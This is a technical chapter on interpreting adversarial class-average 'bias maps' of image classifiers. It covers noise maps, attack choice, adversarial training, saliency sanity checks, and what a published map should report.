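Suppose each perturbation has length one, with a component of $+0.3$ or $-0.3$ along the stroke pattern, depending on its group, and 0.1 along the corner. The rest is particular to each picture. Two perturbations from the same group then have an average cosine of $0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10$, and two from different groups have $-0.09 + 0.01 = -0.08$. The table shows the effect of each average on new eights. An effect of 1 means that the average changes the score gap as much as an equally long step along the picture's own perturbation. These values assume that the perturbations follow the gradient and that the network is roughly linear.

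| Average over | Coherence | Effect on light eights | Effect on dark eights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 eights | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 500 light eights | 0.32 | 0.31 | −0.25 |
| 500 dark eights | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.31 |

The average over all the eights shows only the corner. Its coherence is well above the 0.03 expected from unrelated perturbations, so it would look genuine, and the analyst might conclude that the network mistakes eights for threes mainly because of the corner. The principal directions reveal the error because they also show the stroke pattern, whose eigenvalue in pictures of 784 pixels is about 70 times the average eigenvalue, far more than chance would produce.

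Clustering then separates the perturbations into two groups, and the pictures show that one group comes from light eights and the other from dark ones. To check the split, the analyst sorts a new set of eights by stroke colour, without looking at their perturbations, and averages the perturbations in each group. If the stroke patterns again have opposite signs, the split was not just an artifact of the clustering algorithm. The corner has the same sign in both averages, so the analyst can test it separately by brightening it in new eights of both kinds.

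## Mistakes in reading bias maps

In the worked example of the light and dark eights, the average over all the pictures looked genuine but suggested the wrong cause. Other misreadings are just as easy, because a map doesn't show where its shapes came from. Much of the evidence about these misreadings comes from Borji and Lin's noise averages, which they tested quantitatively as well as by eye.

### Taking resemblance for explanation

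Borji and Lin found that the noise maps of their convolutional network looked like digits, while those of logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (a network without convolutions) and a recurrent network did not. They inferred that convolutional networks may extract features as human vision does and share its biases. The maps' scores when used as templates to classify digits give reason to doubt that inference.

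| Template | Looks like a digit | MNIST test digits classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Noise maps, convolutional network | Yes, for 0 to 7 | 25.8% |
| Noise maps, logistic regression | No | 47.6% |
| Mean training images | Yes | 63.1% |
| Weights of logistic regression | Not described | 83.8% |

The maps that people could read did worse than the ones they couldn't, and the mean images look like digits even though they don't describe any network.

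These figures also put bounds on how often the maps agree with their own models. The convolutional network classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, so its maps can agree with it on at most 25.8% + 0.8% = 26.6% of them. Logistic regression classified 92.46% correctly, so its maps must agree with it on at least 47.6% − 7.54%, or about 40%.

Part of this gap is expected, since a single template per class suits a linear model better than a deep one. The test also lowers the scores of accurate templates. The weights of logistic regression describe that model exactly, apart from one constant per class, yet as templates they score 83.8% instead of 92.46%, presumably because the test leaves out the constants. A low score shows that the convolutional network's maps leave out most of what the network does, but it doesn't prove that the maps are wrong.

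A template can work well without looking like a digit. A classifier can tell a 1 from a 7 using only the bar at the top, since both digits share the long stroke. A map of that classifier would show a bar, not a recognizable 7.

Another problem with the idea of human-like processing is that Borji and Lin also used a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and its maps did not resemble the classes. They suggest that this may be because MNIST images are better aligned. If so, the resemblance depends on the data as much as on the kind of network. A direct test would be to show people and the network the same noise images and compare their answers image by image.

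An analyst can guard against this mistake by measuring how often the maps predict the network's labels for new pictures, and comparing that rate with the rate for mean images. Misclassified pictures are the most useful for this test, because a template that describes the network and one that describes the digits should predict different labels for them. Borji and Lin's network misclassified only about 80 of the 10,000 test digits, so the test needs a larger or harder set of pictures.

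### Generalising from aligned digits

On CIFAR-10, the unrecognisable noise maps classified 23.71% of test pictures correctly, and the mean training images classified 28.69% correctly. Guessing would get 10%, so the maps achieved about 73% of the mean images' gain over chance. On MNIST, where the maps are recognisable, the figure was only about 30%. A map made from photographs can therefore look meaningless and still carry information about the classes, and an analyst who judges by eye would discard it.

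The ImageNet results are much weaker. Borji and Lin gave a million noise patterns to each of seven networks and used the maps to classify the 50,000 validation images. Guessing would give 0.1% accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy of the maps | Classes with no noise patterns, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 0.180% | 564 |
| ResNet101 | 0.152% | 539 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.118% | 998 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.104% | 999 |
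| GoogLeNet | 0.102% | 999 |
| MnasNet | 0.082% | 922 |
| VGG-19 | 0.074% | 994 |

Borji and Lin describe the result for ResNet152 as about twice the chance level and call the investigation promising. Its accuracy of 0.18% means 90 correct answers, where guessing would give 50 with a typical chance variation of about 7. The maps of the two ResNets therefore contain some information. For SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet, only one class has a map, so their scores are no better than guessing.

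The inputs are a simpler explanation for the empty classes than bias in the networks, though Borji and Lin treat these classes as further evidence of bias. The patterns were 32 by 32 pixels and built from the statistics of CIFAR-10 pictures, while the networks had learned from photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Borji and Lin acknowledge the size mismatch and say they accepted it to save computation. GoogLeNet put a million such patterns into one class, but this is weak evidence of how it treats photographs.

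Another mistake is to expect more samples to help when a class receives no patterns. If it receives none of a million, its true share is probably below 3 in a million (the 95% upper limit). Collecting 1,000 patterns for it would then take more than 300 million samples, so changing the inputs is more practical.

One could test how much Borji's adversarial maps depend on the alignment of the digits by shifting every training digit by a few random pixels, retraining the network, and computing the maps again from shifted digits. If the network is as accurate as before but the digits in its maps have blurred or vanished, the clear shapes came from the alignment of the data.

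### Forgetting the inputs and the attack

A noise map describes how a network responds to noise, which it may never receive in use. Borji and Lin's convolutional network classified most white noise as 8, while their multilayer perceptron and recurrent network classified none of it as 1. Borji and Lin suggest that 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. The convolutional network's bias toward 8 on noise doesn't mean that it tends to mistake real digits for eights.

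Their fooling test, run on both digits and noise, shows that a map made from noise may reveal little about digits. The table lists how often the network chose the class of the added map or mean digit. According to a supplementary table, the 21% success rate on digits came from mixtures of four parts map to one part digit.

| Weight of the map or mean digit | Map mixed with noise | Map mixed with digits | Mean digit mixed with digits |
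|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20.7% | 10.2% | 28.0% |
| 0.7 | 42.9% | 12.3% | 83.0% |
| 0.8 | 66.6% | 21.4% | 99.4% |
| 0.9 | 74.3% | 58.7% | 100% |

At equal weight, the map doubled the rate on noise and had almost no effect on digits.

The choice of attack matters as much as the input, because an attack returns only one of many perturbations that would have worked. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest perturbation that changes an image's class, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found. Using a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they stopped after finding 50 such directions for each of 100 test images.

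The later directions were only slightly longer than the first. At a length of 0.25, which changes each pixel value by about one brightness level out of 255 if spread evenly, the first direction cut the network's accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91%, and the tenth cut it to 10.48%. At a length of 0.5, each of the first ten directions cut accuracy to zero.

A linear classifier with ten classes could not have 50 such directions. Nine flat boundaries separate an image's class from the others, and each step of the search uses up one of at most nine independent directions toward them. Without limits on pixel values, the search would end after nine directions. The other 41 exist because the network is nonlinear.

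Two attacks can give different maps of the same network without either being wrong, and low coherence doesn't prove that the pictures in a class have nothing in common. Suppose every picture in a class has the same two perpendicular adversarial directions, $a$ and $b$, both of length one and equally effective. An attack that always finds $a$ gives a map of $a$ with a coherence of 1. An attack that picks one of the two at random for each picture gives $(a + b)/2$, with a coherence of 0.71. With $m$ such directions the coherence is $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.14 for 50, even though all the pictures share all the directions.

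Paiton and colleagues found fewer than 30 adversarial directions for more than 95% of 500 MNIST test digits, and the perturbations soon became much longer along later directions. With perturbations of length 2, accuracy was 1.77% along the first direction, 47.91% along the third and 93.55% along the tenth. There are fewer equally good ways to attack a digit than a photograph, so maps of digits may be easier to reproduce.

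Clipping also changes the directions of perturbations. Paiton and colleagues re-examined two earlier studies that had constructed perpendicular vectors and then clipped the resulting images to the valid pixel range. On 100 MNIST images, clipping left no pair of vectors exactly perpendicular, and in one of the studies the angles became much smaller. This is evidence that clipping can make perturbations look more alike than the attack made them.

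An analyst can guard against misreading a bias map by computing it again with a second attack and a second kind of input, and reporting the cosine similarity between the maps. If the maps differ, the analyst can collect several perpendicular perturbations for each image and look for principal directions across all of them.

### What adversarial training changes

A network trained on adversarial examples gives perturbations that look more meaningful. In Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50, perturbations that changed the prediction from boat to car added shapes like wheels. The perturbations were also longer than the ordinary network's. At a length of 0.5, the first direction cut accuracy only from 90.83% to 65.4%, but it cut the ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

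Size may explain some of the difference in appearance, since people can see a longer perturbation more easily, but it doesn't explain all of it. One altered ship with a perturbation of length 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse with a perturbation of length 1.2 was still clearly a horse.

Adversarial training changed the network, so the readable perturbations it produced are not a clearer view of the ordinary network. The decision boundaries became flatter, and eight of the ten classes had a more varied mix of other classes nearby. In a larger network, a WideResNet, the increase in variety was weaker and appeared in only six classes. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the classes near an image became less related to it in meaning, even though the perturbations looked more meaningful.

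The average of several perturbations can be unreadable even when each one is readable. For example, a perturbation that adds wheels to a boat has to put them under the boat, but boats appear in different places and at different angles, so the wheels may not line up in the average. A greater variety of nearby classes also makes it more important to average each pair of source and target classes separately.

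### Reading blank and bright areas

A blank area in a map can mean that the network ignores those pixels, but clipping or cancellation between pictures can also cause it. A second map, showing the root mean square of each pixel's gradient over the pictures, helps to distinguish these causes.

In the earlier example with the score $x_1 + x_2^2$, the second pixel is blank in the average but is the brighter of the two in the new map. This works only if the gradients keep their sizes. Single-step FGSM perturbations all have size $\epsilon$ before clipping, so their root mean square is the same at nearly every pixel.

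The network may still respond to a larger change at a pixel that is blank in both maps, because a hidden unit that is switched off has a gradient of zero. The only way to rule this out is to change the area and run the network again.

A bright area in a bias map shows that changing those pixels would move the score, but the pixels may not influence the network's ordinary decisions. In a linear classifier, pixel $j$ contributes $w_j (x_j - x'_j)$ to the difference in score between pictures $x$ and $x'$, so a pixel with the same value in both contributes nothing, however large its weight. The corners of MNIST images are nearly always black, so a bright corner in a map may reveal a possible trigger but can hardly explain how the network tells ordinary digits apart.

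In photographs, a bright area may also just mark where objects usually appear, as in the average heatmap of ships. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of heatmaps for detectors of AI-generated pictures, criticises papers that print a few maps as illustrations, because readers can't tell whether a map is informative or just reflects a general preference for certain positions. In that task, the evidence was a texture spread over the whole picture, which a map of bright spots shows poorly.

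An analyst can compare the map with those for other classes. An area that is bright in all of them is weak evidence about any one class. The next step is to change a bright area in real pictures. Blanking it out is a doubtful test because the result no longer resembles the training data. Copying in the same area from another picture keeps the pixels realistic but can leave a visible seam. Swapping other areas of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from the swap itself.

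### Tests borrowed from other visual explanations

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and checking whether the maps changed. Plain gradients changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradient entries during the backward pass, stayed almost the same even after all the weights had been randomized.

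Adebayo and colleagues also got mixed results, relevant to bias maps, from methods that multiply gradients by the input. A bird was still visible in the maps after they randomised the weights in several blocks of layers, because it came from the input. The rank correlation between the old and new maps also stayed high when they ignored the signs, but with the signs included, it dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The input's effect on the maps was especially strong on MNIST, where the background is zero.

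The same test works on class averages and needs no retraining. If the analyst gives the network random weights and a digit still appears in the map, training cannot have produced it. A mean of adversarial examples that start from real digits would probably fail because it contains the mean input. Mean perturbations are less likely to fail, but they can. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one layer of random 3-by-3 filters followed by ReLUs, and showed that its gradient marks the edges in a picture. A uniform area switches the units on or off in the same pattern everywhere, and an edge breaks that pattern. If the digits are aligned, these edges could survive averaging and form the outline of a digit the network never learned. The outline would follow the source digit, so it should look similar for every target.

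Adebayo and colleagues' other test keeps the pictures and shuffles their training labels. They trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the random labels, then compared the maps with those of normally trained networks. If the same test is applied to class averages, the pictures labelled 8 are a random mixture of all ten digits, so the map for class 8 should no longer look like an 8. If it does, the shape comes from the starting pictures or how the analyst grouped them.

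A changed map is weaker evidence than an unchanged one. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), random weights may make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier. A class average could then fade just because the perturbations vary more, so the randomised run needs enough pictures to reduce the noise in its average to the level in the original run. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a checklist for reporting such maps, calls both randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for a given task.

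The same checklist describes insertion curves, which test whether the brightest parts of a map matter most. The usual version starts from a blurred picture, restores the pixels in order of importance and plots the model's prediction. For a class average, the analyst can add the largest 1% of the map's entries to new pictures, then 5%, 20% and so on, and plot the change in the score gap. The curve should rise faster than when the same entries are added in random order. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* cites evidence that tiny changes to the input and arbitrary design choices can alter the results of such tests, so a small difference between two curves means little.

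An analyst can check a bias map by planting a marker in the training pictures, so that the right answer is known. In an exercise from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the reader puts a white 5×5-pixel square in the top left corner of every training picture of a car, and none of a cat, then counts how often the peak of a heatmap falls inside the square. A class average has only one peak, so to measure a hit rate the analyst would train many networks with the marker in different places. In pictures of 32×32 pixels, a peak at a random position would hit the square 2.4% of the time. Borji's patch experiments resemble this test but give no hit rate.

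### When the map leaves the network's usual path

Feature visualisation is closer to Borji's method than saliency maps are. It starts from noise and changes the picture step by step until one unit of the network responds as strongly as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to the network can make these pictures show anything. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the method's synthetic pictures. The altered network used its normal units for photographs and switched to others for synthetic pictures. Its visualisations could then show the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

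An attacker could probably hide a backdoor from maps based on blank images or noise in the same way, because those inputs are just as easy to recognise. Small perturbations of real pictures would be harder to recognise, which is another reason to start from real pictures when the model comes from an untrusted source.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered network. They compared which units responded to a visualisation of a class and which responded to photographs of the same class. On their similarity scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The similarity was near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only towards the end. On CIFAR-10, Borji and Lin likewise found that the average responses to noise and to real pictures of a class were very similar in the last layer but less so in earlier ones. A network can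 therefore give noise and photographs the same label after processing them quite differently.

One can check a class average by adding the map to new pictures and comparing each layer's responses with its responses to real pictures of the target class. If they match only in the last layers, the map shows a way to reach the label that ordinary pictures of the class don't use.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs give a network's highest and lowest responses is not enough to predict its response to other inputs. This holds even for a linear function of two or more pixels. Its maximum sets every pixel to black or white according to the sign of its weight, so weights of $(2.0, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 2.0)$ give the same picture. The theorem does not cover averages of full gradients, which do recover the weights of a linear function. But keeping only the signs of the gradients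 loses the sizes of the weights, and so do attacks with steps so large that most pixels end up black or white. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore, not to confirm, and always alongside real examples from the data. Class averages should be used in the same way.

### What a published map should state

A reader can judge a bias map only if its publisher gives the following details:

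- **Model:** the architecture, training data and test accuracy, whether training included adversarial examples, and how many independently trained networks gave a similar map.
- **Inputs:** whether they were blank images, noise or real pictures, how many there were per class, and whether the network had trained on them.
- **Attack:** the loss, the source and target classes, the step size, the number of steps, the total limit and the clipping rule.
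- **Average:** whether it is a mean of perturbations or of adversarial examples, how the results were grouped and scaled, and what baseline was subtracted.
- **Group sizes:** the number of pictures and the success rate for each map, with empty classes listed as empty.
- **Stability:** the coherence, the cosine between maps from two halves of the data, and the cosine between maps from different attacks and inputs.
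- **Effect:** the change in predictions on new pictures, next to the results for a random mixture of the attacks and for the difference between class means, both at equal length.
- **Controls:** the same map for a network with random weights and, if the claim concerns a backdoor, for several clean networks.
- **Display:** the colour scale, the largest value in each map, and how the maps in the figure were chosen. If there are too many classes to show, a random selection is better than the clearest ones.
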